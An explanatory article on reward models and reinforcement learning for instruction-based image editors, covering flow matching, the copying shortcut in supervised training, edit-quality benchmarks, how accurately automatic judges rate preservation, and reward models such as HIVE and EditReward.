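# Reward models and reinforcement learning for instruction-based image editors

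## Image editors that follow instructions, and why they are trained with rewards

An instruction-based image editor is a generative model that takes a picture, called the source image, and a written instruction, such as "make the car red", and returns a changed picture. Some instructions affect one part of the picture, such as removing a lamp post or changing the word on a sign, and others affect all of it, such as turning a photograph into an ink drawing. The user does not mark the area to edit, so the editor has to work out from the words alone what to change and what to leave.

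Researchers judge an edited image on three qualities. Instruction following is whether the editor made the requested change fully and correctly. Preservation is whether the rest of the image stayed the same. Image quality is whether the result looks plausible and free of artifacts, regardless of the instruction. An edit can succeed on one and fail on another. For example, an editor that turns a car red as requested but also repaints the rest of the street has followed the instruction but failed at preservation, a fault known as over-editing.

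Developers first train an editor on examples. Since 2025, many have added a second stage, in which the editor makes several attempts, a scoring model grades them, and training shifts the editor toward the better ones. Developers add this stage because of how these editors work and what they don't learn from examples.

### The open editors

OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Gemini edit pictures well, but outsiders cannot retrain them. Research on reward training therefore uses editors with public weights, four of which appear repeatedly.

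The Chinese company StepFun released Step1X-Edit in April 2025. *Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator joined to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. Black Forest Labs followed in June with FLUX.1 Kontext. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, of which the open one, [dev], has 12 billion parameters. *OmniGen2* (2025), from the same month, covers editing and in-context generation, which means rendering a subject from one picture in a new scene. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen-Image-Edit on the 20-billion-parameter generator presented in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), and has released two dated updates, 2509 and 2511. The October 2026 benchmark *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) includes newer editors, among them Qwen-Image-3.0, FireRed-Image-Edit-1.1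 and LongCat-Image-Edit. The older four still matter because many reward experiments start from them.

Image editors that follow instructions are all image generators that take a source image as a second input. Batifol and colleagues write the goal as a conditional distribution, p(x | y, c), where x is the target image, y the source image and c the instruction. If y is empty, the same network generates images from text alone.

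The editing network needs the source image as input. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent, and the generator works on latents. Batifol and colleagues cut the source latent into tokens and append them to the tokens of the image being generated. The Qwen team feeds the source image in twice, once through a vision-language model, whose features capture what the image shows, and once through the autoencoder, whose features capture how it looks in detail. The team found that the vision-language features improved instruction following and that the autoencoder features helped the editor keep the look and structure of the source.

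### Flow matching

These editors make pictures by flow matching, that is, by training a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to an image. Take a finished picture x_0 and a grid of pure random noise x_1 of the same size, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the picture and at t = 1 it is noise. In between it moves along a straight line, and its velocity along that line is constant:

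v = x_1 − x_0

The network v_θ receives the mixture x_t, the time t and a condition c, and has to predict that velocity. The loss is the squared error, averaged over pictures, noise draws and times:

L(θ) = E [ ‖ v − v_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² ]

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8 in the picture and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. A network that predicts −1.2 has in effect recovered the original 0.8, since going back half a unit of time gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8.

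The network's prediction cannot be exact, because many pictures could have produced the same noisy mixture. Training with squared error pushes the network to predict the average of all of them. This average is blurry when t is near 1 and gets sharper as the noise decreases, so generation takes many small steps instead of one.

To generate, the developer draws fresh noise and solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) from t = 1 back to t = 0:

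dx_t = v_θ(x_t, t, c) dt

At each step, the solver uses the network to compute a velocity and moves the image slightly in the opposite direction. Batifol and colleagues report that generating an image usually takes 50 to 250 network evaluations, which is slow enough that they used separate training to reduce the number of steps.

Sampling this way is deterministic, so the same starting noise, source image and instruction always produce the same edit. Two attempts at one request can differ only if they start from different noise. This is fine for users, but reinforcement learning relies on trying things out, and the Qwen team notes that a procedure with no randomness does not suit exploration. For this reason, some learning rules for editors add randomness at every step.

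For editing, c holds both the instruction and the source image, and x_0 is the edited image. The path therefore runs from noise to the edited image without passing through the source image, which the network receives only as part of c.

### What training on finished edits leaves undone

Supervised fine-tuning continues the flow-matching training of a working generator on editing examples. Each example contains a source image, an instruction and a target image, and the target serves as x_0.

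Almost nobody has a million photographs paired with professionally edited versions, so developers generate the pairs. For adding and removing objects, Liu and colleagues used one model to label the things in a picture, another to trace their outlines, and a third to paint over them. Two language models then drafted the instructions, and people reviewed them. For changes of pose, they took pairs of video frames in which only the foreground had moved and had GPT-4o describe the difference. For some drawn styles, they started with the stylized picture and generated a realistic photograph as the source, because the two matched better that way. They generated more than 20 million triplets of source image, instruction and edited image, and about one in twenty survived filtering.

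An editor trained on such pairs reproduces the tendencies of whatever made them. Batifol and colleagues count this among the main shortcomings of earlier editors, since it limits how varied and realistic the edits can be. Gaps in the data carry over as well. Ye, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ImgEdit* that the editor UltraEdit did badly at removing objects, and traced this to its training set, which had no removal examples. Each new kind of edit also needs its own finished targets, and nobody can produce these for hard edits.

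*UniWorld-V2* (UniWorld team, 2025) warns that supervised editors tend to ignore complex instructions and merely reconstruct the input. *FUSE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of editors that receive the raw latent of the source image, such as Step1X-Edit, arguing that the network copies the latent instead of learning to edit.

A network can reach a low loss by copying the source image. Rearranging the interpolation formula gives v = (x_t − x_0) / t, so predicting the velocity amounts to predicting the target image. If the edit should change 1% of the picture, a network that always predicts the source as the target has zero error on the other 99%. Such small edits are common in some datasets. Ye and colleagues found that the edit covers less than 1% of the image in 16% of the pairs in AnyEdit, 9% in UltraEdit and 8% in SEED-Data-Edit, and they reduced this share to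 0.8% in their own dataset. Copying still does not minimize the loss, because errors in the edited region count, but on such pairs its loss is only slightly higher than that of a correct edit.

### Scoring the editor's own attempts

The alternative is to sample several edits of the same source image and instruction from different starting noise, score each one, and adjust the editor's weights so that edits like the high-scoring ones become more likely and edits like the low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the editor is the policy, the score is the reward, and the edits sampled for one request form a group. Training compares the edits within each group with each other.

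This procedure uses no target images. The UniWorld team trained on 27,572 source images and instructions, with no finished edits. The procedure also doesn't assume, as supervised training implicitly does, that each request has one right answer. There are many acceptable ways to make a car red, and the flow-matching loss penalizes all but one of them, while a score can accept any of them. A score can also directly penalize an output that just copies the source image, since the judge checks whether the car is red.

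Scores can also come from people. The Qwen team had people pick the best and worst of several images generated from the same prompt and trained Qwen-Image on those choices at fairly large scale. They then used a reward model, which stands in for the human judge, for a smaller final round. The model's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on GenEval, which tests whether images generated from text contain the right objects in the right colors and places. This result is for text-to-image generation, but the method also applies to editing.

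Training with rewards depends on a model's scores, whereas supervised training uses target images that a developer can inspect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Your Critic* that the accuracy of the scoring model limits the quality of the edits, and they find that general vision-language models hallucinate details, overlook objects and reason poorly about space. A badly designed reward can even bring back the copying problem by giving copying a high score.

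### How GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit grade an edit

Two test sets, both graded by a vision-language model, provide the closest thing the field has to an agreed score.

GEdit-Bench arrived with Step1X-Edit. Liu and colleagues collected more than a thousand real editing requests from Reddit and similar places and kept 606, in 11 categories. The grading follows a scheme by Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*. A grader gives each edit four marks from 0 to 10. Two concern semantic consistency: how well the edit carries out the instruction, and how far it avoids over-editing. Two concern perceptual quality: how natural the picture looks, and how free it is of artifacts. For the second pair the grader receives only the edited picture, because Ku and colleagues worried that the source image and instruction would confuse it. The overall score is

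O = √( min(consistency marks) × min(quality marks) )

An edit that scores 9 for success, 4 for over-editing, 8 for naturalness and 7 for artifacts gets √(4 × 7), or about 5.3, while a plain average would be 7. A source image returned unchanged should get 0 for success and therefore 0 overall, even though it preserves everything. The grading instructions include a warning that the two pictures may look identical because the edit failed.

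The formula applies to each picture before averaging, so outright failures lower the overall score considerably. Step1X-Edit averages 7.13 for consistency and 7.00 for quality on the English instructions but only 6.44 overall, which can only happen if some edits score very low on one measure and well on the other.

ImgEdit, from Ye and colleagues, has 734 cases in its basic suite. The grader scores instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation from 1 to 5, and the scores for quality and preservation can't exceed the score for adherence. An unchanged picture that gets 1 for adherence therefore also gets 1 for preservation.

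GPT-4.1 is the usual grader for both, though not consistently. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues label their results GPT-4.1 in the tables and GPT-4o in the text. With GPT-4.1 grading, the UniWorld team reports these ImgEdit scores, before any reward training of its own:

| Editor | Overall | Removing an object | Extracting an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
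| Step1X-Edit | 3.06 | 2.41 | 1.76 | 4.63 |
| OmniGen2 | 3.44 | 3.20 | 1.77 | 4.81 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 3.71 | 3.09 | 2.04 | 4.51 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.27 | 4.14 | 3.43 | 4.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 4.35 | 4.52 | 4.04 | 4.84 |

Every editor does better at restyling, where an unedited copy of the source gets almost nothing right, than at removal, where a copy gets nearly everything right. This fits the copying shortcut but doesn't prove it. Extraction, which cuts an object out onto a blank background, also changes most of the picture, yet the editors in the first four rows do worst at it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good training examples.

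Neither test set covers everything people ask for. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) criticizes GEdit-Bench for having no changes of viewpoint or structure. GEdit-Bench's successor, *GEditBench v2* (2026), adds camera motion, size adjustment and chart editing, among other tasks.

A larger worry is that the automatic grader may not agree with people. Liu and colleagues asked 55 participants to rate edits by four systems. On the cases where every system returned a picture, participants rated Gemini 2 Flash highest, at 7.11, and ByteDance's Doubao lowest, at 6.32. The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, ranked Doubao second, at 7.14, and Gemini last, at 6.48. Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's popularity to how well it preserved the identity of the people and objects in the picture. If they are right, GPT-4.1 gave preservation much less weight than the participants did.

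Better graders have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two 0-to-10 scores and the geometric mean, and measures how closely a grader's ranking of pictures follows the human ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement. On a mix of generated and edited images, the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 0.49, while the paper's own grader, trained for the job on about 38,000 examples, reached 0.60.

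## What makes an edit good and how well automatic judges see it

An automatic grader can disagree with people because it overlooks something in the picture, such as a face that changed in the background, or because it detects the change but gives it less weight than people do. To tell these apart, researchers need exact definitions of what makes an edit good and human ratings that follow those definitions.

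### Three qualities and where they blur

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces one test set for editors and another for the models that judge them. It breaks instruction following into parts: whether the editor picked the right object, made the right change to it, met every condition in the instruction and inferred what the user only implied. Some instructions ask for a scene at a later time or the outcome of a chemical reaction, which the editor has to work out before drawing it.

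*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* also divides preservation into two requirements. Regions outside the edit should stay the same, and the edited object should keep every trait the instruction did not mention. For example, if the instruction is to make a car red, it should still be the same model with the same dent in its door.

Image quality covers whether light and shadow are consistent, whether objects have the right shape, and whether there are seams, blur or garbled letters. A person can rate it from the edited image alone, but needs the request to rate instruction following, and both the request and the source image to rate preservation.

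These definitions are easy to apply to a red car. Other requests are harder.

Suppose the instruction is "remove the man on the left" and the man casts a shadow. An editor that deletes him but leaves the shadow has followed the instruction literally and kept everything else, yet the picture is wrong. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2025) told its raters to treat an object that casts no shadow as a fault of visual quality, and a shadow with no object is the same kind of error. A rater could also mark the edit down on instruction following, on the view that removing a man means removing every trace of him. Either way, an editor that removes the shadow should lose no points for preservation. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) separates necessary changes from unintended ones and argues that a judge needs the instruction and the context of the whole scene to tell them apart. The source image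 does not show the wall behind the man, so a judge can only check that the new wall looks plausible.

Replacing the background is a different problem because the light on the subject has to change too. If the user moves a studio portrait to a beach at sunset, nearly every pixel of the woman's face and clothes should change, but she must remain the same person in the same dress. An editor that keeps the studio light preserves her original pixels more closely but makes a worse picture.

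Style transfer changes every pixel by design. *IE-Critic-R1* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "make it a claymation style", which may alter structure, texture and lines throughout, with "remove her earrings", which should leave nearly everything about the woman alone. A restyled image should still keep the same objects, in the same number and positions, and the same people. Even this requirement is loose, since a clay figure can't have exactly the person's face.

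Some instructions are hard to judge because they involve matters of degree. If the request is "Move the cup slightly left", a shift of a few pixels is invisible and a shift across the table is too large, but raters will disagree about where to draw the line in between. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases in which its own judge misjudged degree. For "Make the man handsome", the editor smoothed the man's skin a little, and the judge gave 0 out of 25 because it found no visible difference. When asked to remove a radiator and turn a cat brown, the editor removed the radiator but left severe orange artifacts on the cat, and the judge still gave 22 out of 25. Written scales only partly solve this problem. On Wu and colleagues' four-point scale, an edit that misses a small detail earns a 3 and one that carries out only part of the request earns a 2, so the rater still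 has to decide what counts as small.

### Why image similarity makes a poor reward

Judging preservation requires knowing the instruction. If the only difference between the original and edited pictures is that a woman's earrings are gone, preservation is perfect for the instruction "remove her earrings" but not for "make her jacket blue", which doesn't mention the earrings. A score that depends only on the two pictures is the same for both instructions, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

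This is the basic problem with the older automatic measures. LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. SSIM compares their structure. CLIP and DINO are models that turn a picture into a vector, and researchers use the similarity of the two vectors as a score. None of these measures takes the instruction as input. They also share a property that is harmless in a report and harmful in a reward: each reaches its best value when the two pictures are identical. If s is the similarity, y the source image and x the edit, then

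s(x, y) ≤ s(y, y)

An editor that learns to raise s can do no better than return the source.

CLIP can also compare a picture with a text, because its developers trained it to match images with captions. This gives a rough measure of instruction following, but it ignores the source image, so it does not penalize an editor for repainting the whole street. Adding the two CLIP scores does not solve the problem, because the sum applies the same trade-off between changing the picture and preserving it to every edit. Turning a picture into claymation requires a very different trade-off from editing a pair of earrings.

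Luo and colleagues' own results show how little can be learned from these numbers. They trained the editor OmniGen2 with rewards from their judge, and its ImgEdit score rose from 3.40 to 3.63. On a separate set of edits, CLIP's measure of agreement with the text moved only from 0.309 to 0.310. CLIP's similarity between edit and source rose from 0.876 to 0.900. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be, but an editor that had learned to make smaller changes would produce the same rise.

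Qu and colleagues tested how much less accurate automatic scores are without the source image and the instruction. They collected nearly 4,000 edits, had 15 people rate each one, and measured how closely automatic scores matched the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Q-Align, an image-quality scorer, reached 0.52 from the edited picture alone and 0.60 with the source image and instruction added. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 0.63 to 0.82, but the 0.82 is for a version fine-tuned on the ratings, so the added input may not explain the whole gain. Researchers now use vision-language models as judges mainly because these models can take two pictures and a sentence together.

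### Where each system puts preservation

Researchers mostly agree on the three qualities but not on how many scores to give, and the same label can cover different things. The table shows how the main reward models, the IE-Bench ratings of Qu and colleagues, and the EditReward-Compass test set divide the qualities. FIRM is the family of reward models from Zhao and colleagues.

| System | Instruction following | Preservation | Image quality |
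|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | "instruction following", 1–4 | part of "instruction following" | "visual quality", 1–4 |
| EditScore | "semantic consistency", 0–25 | part of "semantic consistency" | "perceptual quality", 0–25 |
| FIRM | "execution", 1–5 | "consistency", 1–5 | no score |
| PreserveReward | no score | "consistency", 0–25 | no score |
| IE-Bench | "text alignment" | "fidelity" | "quality" |
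| EditReward-Compass | "instruction awareness" | "visual consistency" | "visual quality" |

The difference matters when an edit does well on one quality and badly on another. Suppose an editor turns the car red as requested but visibly alters the street. Wu and colleagues' guidelines give this edit a 2 for instruction following, the same score as an edit that leaves the street alone but only half completes the request. A developer who sees only the 2 can't tell which happened. On FIRM's scales, the first edit could get a 5 for execution and a 2 for consistency.

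EditScore partly merges the two qualities. Its semantic consistency score contains a mark for each, and Luo and colleagues use the marks separately when they test it. EditReward has no such marks, so *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* leaves its preservation result blank. One advantage of merging is that the developer doesn't have to choose a rule for combining separate scores.

### How far people agree

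A judge can't match people better than the ratings allow. Wu and colleagues report how consistent their trained raters were, using Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement between raters, D_o, with the disagreement expected if the marks fell at random, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The version for ordered scales counts a 1 against a 4 as a larger disagreement than a 3 against a 4. Across all their data, alpha was 0.668 for instruction following, meaning raters disagreed about a third as much as they would by chance, and 0.597 for visual quality, or about two-fifths as much. Fleiss' kappa, which counts only identical marks as agreement, was much lower, at 0.40 and 0.31, so many of the disagreements were between neighboring marks.

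Wu and colleagues conclude that visual quality is the more subjective of the two. Subjectivity limits an automatic judge's agreement with human raters to less than 100%, but this limit can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. Suppose two raters each pick the better of two edits nine times in ten, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%.

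Some older test sets leave almost no room to measure a better judge, because current models already agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. On ImagenHub, which has three ratings per edit on a three-step scale, the rank correlation between one person's ratings and another's is 0.418. Wu and colleagues found correlations with human ratings of 0.416 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.409 for GPT-5.

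Preservation is different, as an experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. Four experts first ranked sets of edits individually. Then eight experts worked in four pairs, and each pair examined the images together and talked until they agreed. The table gives the share of cases in which the individual experts, or the pairs, produced identical rankings.

| | Experts alone | Pairs who discuss |
|---|---|---|
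| Instruction following | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Preservation | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Discussion helped most on preservation, which Luo and colleagues attribute to slight background distortions being easy for one person to miss. The results support this explanation, because the four pairs rarely differed from one another after discussion. If preservation were mainly a matter of taste, discussion might have settled disagreements within each pair, but the pairs would still have differed. When an automatic judge does badly on preservation against ratings like these, noisy ratings are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

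### Ranking pairs of edits

Luo and colleagues used the discussion method to build EditReward-Bench, a test set for judges. It covers 13 tasks, including adding, removing and replacing objects, retouching portraits, changing text and combining several edits in one request. The edited images come from 11 editors, ranging from the early MagicBrush to GPT-Image-1 and Gemini. For each request, two experts ranked five edits and could put edits of similar quality in the same tier. The benchmark splits each ranking into pairs and leaves out ties. For example, if edit 3 is best, 1 and 2 tie for second, and 4 and 5 tie for last, the ranking yields eight pairs. The full set has 3,072 pairs: 944 for instruction following, 890 for preservation and 1,238 for overall quality.

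The judge scores each edit separately. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the human-preferred edit a strictly higher score. These are the results for general-purpose models that nobody had trained to rate edits:

| Judge | Instruction following | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.777 | 0.669 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.703 | 0.560 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.602 | 0.705 |
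| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.540 | 0.435 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.498 | 0.376 | 0.563 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.458 | 0.325 | 0.432 |

Every automatic judge did worse on preservation than on instruction following, while the experts showed the opposite pattern after discussion. The judges were weakest on preservation when the request was to add, remove or replace an object. GPT-5 scored only 0.538 on preservation for these edits, compared with 0.741 for background changes and object extraction.

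Luo and colleagues describe the 72B model's 0.435 as worse than random chance. That is true of the number, but it doesn't mean that the model prefers the worse edit. Under the strict rule a tied score counts as an error, and ties are common when a model gives whole-number marks to two similar pictures. If a judge ties on a share τ of the pairs and is right on a share q of the others, its accuracy is

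(1 − τ) × q

Because ties count as errors, a judge that ties on 40% of pairs and is right on 75% of the rest scores 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from a coin flip that never ties. Ties probably explain the 7B model's 0.325, since without them it would have picked the worse edit about two times in three, and reversing its answers would produce a decent judge. Finer scales should leave fewer ties, and they help up to a point. GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 0.730 on a 0 to 10 scale to 0.755 on a 0 to 25 scale. GPT-4.1 also improved over that range, but its accuracy fell when the scale was extended to 30.

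Counting ties as errors is still reasonable for a reward model, because equal scores give no signal for training the editor to favor one edit over the other.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because an appendix to the same paper gives different numbers for the same models on the same test. For the 72B model, it gives 0.624 for instruction following and 0.510 for preservation. In both sets of figures, instruction following is higher than preservation.

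Wu and colleagues' test set, also called EditReward-Bench, has 500 groups of edits, each rated by three experts. The team favored groups whose edits had similar scores. A test item contains two, three or four edits, and a judge passes only if it orders every pair in the item correctly, which for four edits means six pairs. GPT-5 passed 57.5% of the two-edit items, 38.5% of the three-edit items and 12.8% of the four-edit items. Random guessing passes 25.8% of the two-edit items, so readers can't compare these percentages with Luo and colleagues' accuracies. Size did not help the open models here, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 52.7% of the two-edit items and the 32B version 50.5%. The labels put over-editing under instruction following, so readers also can't use this test set to measure how well a judge assesses preservation alone.

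### Measuring the size of the error

FIRM-Bench, from Zhao and colleagues, measures the average distance between a judge's score and an expert's, known as the mean absolute error. It has 301 edits that experts scored for execution and 256 that they scored for consistency, on scales from 1 to 5. The edits were selected so that each score is about equally common, so a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of about 1.2.

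Gemini-3-Pro had an error of 0.54 on execution and 0.57 on consistency, roughly half the error of a judge that always answers 3. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, had errors of 0.72 and 0.91, so on consistency its error was only about a quarter lower than that judge's.

Part of the weakness comes from the scoring task itself. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model often misses a change when rating an edit but mentions the same change when asked to describe the differences between the two pictures. The errors also tend to raise scores. When Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose Qwen3-VL models as judges during reward training, the models consistently gave higher scores than their own specialized judge, which they attribute to small changes that the general models overlooked.

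### Pairs from the same editor

In reward training, all the edits in a group come from one editor, while most older test sets compare edits from different editors. An early editor and a recent one often differ so much that the choice is easy. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* addresses this with EditReward-Compass, a test set for judges. In many of its 2,251 pairs, the same editor made both edits for the same request, with randomness added during sampling as in Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow models. Three experts proposed the pairs, five others checked them, and a pair stayed in only if all five agreed. This makes the labels very clean but also removes the cases on which reasonable people differ.

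The test covers 21 judges. A selection of those that nobody had trained on edits:

| Judge | Instruction following | Preservation | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.832 | 0.600 | 0.446 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.804 | 0.598 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking | 0.796 | 0.566 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.747 | 0.485 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.676 | 0.396 | 0.365 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.427 | 0.217 | 0.315 |

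GPT-4.1 does better on instruction following here than on the EditScore team's test set, and considerably worse on preservation. That would be expected if two edits from the same editor usually differ in small, unrequested details, but the two test sets also use different tasks and prompts. The image-quality column is less reliable than the others because the test set focuses on the other two qualities.

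Replacing EditScore's prompt with a detailed scoring guide raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy from 0.34 to 0.47. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised average accuracy for all six Qwen models tested both ways, but it did not always improve accuracy on preservation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 0.728 to 0.807 on instruction following but fell from 0.548 to 0.507 on preservation, and two of the other five models also got worse on preservation. Longer reasoning seems to help a model work out what the user wanted more reliably than it helps the model find small differences between two pictures.

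### The newest judges

The most recent figures, from November 2026, cover preservation only. On the EditScore team's EditReward-Bench, Li and colleagues measured 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, 79.0% for GPT-6-Sol, 76.9% for Kimi-K3, the best open general-purpose model, and 73.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 scored 66.9% a year earlier, so general-purpose models have closed much of the gap without any training on edits. GPT-6.1-Sol also scored 80.9% on adding, removing and replacing objects, where GPT-5 had been close to chance.

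Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. On EditReward-Compass, Li and colleagues report 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on preservation, while the paper that introduced the test set reports 60.0%. Different prompts could explain a gap of that size, given how much a new prompt improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score.

The strongest judges are also the hardest to use. Each step in Luo and colleagues' training runs required 576 calls to the judge, and Li and colleagues argue that the price and delay of commercial models limit their use at that volume. The smaller open models are much cheaper to run but do far worse without special training. On the same preservation pairs, Qwen3.8-27B reached 59.8% and Qwen3.5-9B reached 39.8%.

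## Reward models trained on human preferences

General-purpose judges that need little enough compute for reward training are poor at rating edits, especially on preservation. One remedy is to collect ratings from people and train a smaller model to predict them. Researchers first tried this for image editing in 2023, when editors were far weaker than today's.

### A single score from ranked edits

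In *HIVE*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) retrained InstructPix2Pix, the first editor to work from a plain written instruction, on about 1.45 million examples. They took 3,634 pictures with instructions, generated five edits of each, and had an annotator rank the five from best to worst. The annotator could also flag a set, for instance because all five edits looked alike, failed to follow the instruction, or matched the source. Three in five sets were flagged, and 1,285 of the remaining 1,412 went into training. Five ranked edits make ten pairs, so the reward model learned from at most 12,850 comparisons.

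The model was built on BLIP, a network that its developers had trained to match pictures with captions. It takes the source image, the edited image and the instruction, and returns one number, R. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers edit i to edit j depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(i ≻ j) = e^(R_i) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j))

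Scores of 1 and 0 give a 73% chance that the first edit wins. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable.

They did not use this reward the way developers use rewards now. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples would have meant running the whole generation process for every update, with as many as 1,000 steps per image, and they judged that too expensive. Instead they worked out which distribution of edits has the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original editor:

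ρ*(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · e^(R(x, c)/η)

Here p is the original editor's distribution and η sets the strength of the penalty. The formula reweights p, so multiplying the loss on each existing training example by e^(R/η) approximates it. With η = 1, an example with reward 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one with reward 1. The other method sorted the training examples into five equal groups by reward and added a sentence to each instruction, from "The image quality is one out of five" for the lowest group to "five out of five" for the highest. At generation time, every instruction includes the "five out of five" sentence. The two methods did about equally well, and the main results use the added sentence.

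HIVE, an image editor trained with human feedback, got about 25% more votes than the same editor without that feedback when three people voted on each of 1,000 edits of real photographs. Its success rate on "add" instructions was 28.7%, up from 23.5% without the feedback. The reward model scored images already in the training set, so the editor got no feedback on its own edits. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also note that ranking can't help when every edit in a set fails in the same way.

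### From ratings to 200,000 pairs

Two years later, Wu and colleagues built EditReward on a much larger set of ratings. They gathered 9,557 images with editing instructions, 5,611 from the Emu Edit test set and the rest from MagicBrush, AnyEdit, GEdit-Bench, ImgEdit and a set of their own. Six editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, Step1X-Edit and OmniGen2, produced 12 edits per request, and annotators rated seven chosen at random. A single annotator scored each of these edits from 1 to 4, separately for instruction following and visual quality.

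The "over 200K" preference pairs are derived from these scores, not from direct comparisons. Each request has seven edits, which form 21 pairs, so the 9,557 requests yield 200,697 pairs. These pairs come from fewer separate human judgments, about 67,000 edits with two scores each. Wu and colleagues cross-checked random samples of the ratings during annotation, which would catch some errors but not all.

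EditReward was trained on edits made for requests from GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit, which developers also use to test editors. This does not leak target images, but the reward may be more accurate on those two tests than on requests from real users.

### Scores with a margin of error

EditReward consists of a vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, with small scoring heads on top. Wu and colleagues trained both the vision-language model and the heads. For each quality, the heads output the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over scores. The variance lets EditReward represent that some edits are hard to judge, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats every label as equally reliable.

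Wu and colleagues compute the probability of a preference by integrating over the two distributions, a method they took from HPSv3, a reward model for text-to-image generation. If the scores of edits A and B are independent, the probability that A's is higher is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is −log P for the edit that the human scores put first.

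There are two qualities but only one preference per pair, so the model has to combine them. The final version averages the two means. If the two quality scores are also independent, the variance of their average is a quarter of the sum of their variances. Suppose the model gives these means and standard deviations to two attempts at "make the car red":

| | Instruction following | Visual quality | Average |
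|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 3.4 ± 0.4 | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 0.36 |
| Edit B | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 2.8 ± 0.43 |

The averages differ by 0.3 and the combined standard deviation is 0.56, so P(A ≻ B) = Φ(0.53), or about 0.70. The loss is 0.35 if the annotator's scores favored A and 1.22 if they favored B. Halving all the standard deviations raises the probability to 0.86 and changes the two losses to 0.15 and 1.95. Smaller variances thus reduce the loss a little when the predicted preference is right but increase it much more when the prediction is wrong, so training pushes the model toward larger variances on edits where the human scores are hard to predict.

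Ties need separate treatment, and they are common when the scales have only four steps. Suppose edit A scored 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, and edit B scored 3 on both. The totals are equal. Wu and colleagues turn such a pair into two training examples, one labeled A over B and the other B over A. They argue that the contradiction pushes the model to learn how the two qualities trade off, and they report a smoother training curve. A simpler account is available if the loss depends only on the averaged scores. The two examples then contribute

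−log P − log(1 − P)

which is smallest at P = ½, so together they teach the model to rate the two edits as equal.

EditReward's comparison of training with and without split examples doesn't establish whether splitting helps, because the amount of data also changes, from 130,000 examples without splitting to 200,000 with it. The larger, split set raised accuracy on GenAI-Bench from 62.24 to 63.97 and the ImagenHub correlation from 32.45 to 36.18, but lowered the score on the team's own EditReward-Bench from 37.81 to 36.78.

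### Which design choices mattered

In their clearest ablation, Wu and colleagues compared two losses, training one version of their reward model to predict the annotator's total score for each edit and another to predict which edit in a pair was better. On GenAI-Bench, a set of human comparisons between edits, the first reached 49.62% and the second 63.97%. On ImagenHub, their correlations with human ratings (times 100) were 13.40 and 36.18. The second version probably did better because a model predicting totals also has to reproduce how strict each annotator was and how hard each request was. Comparing two edits of the same request removes the effect of difficulty, and also the effect of strictness if one person rated both.

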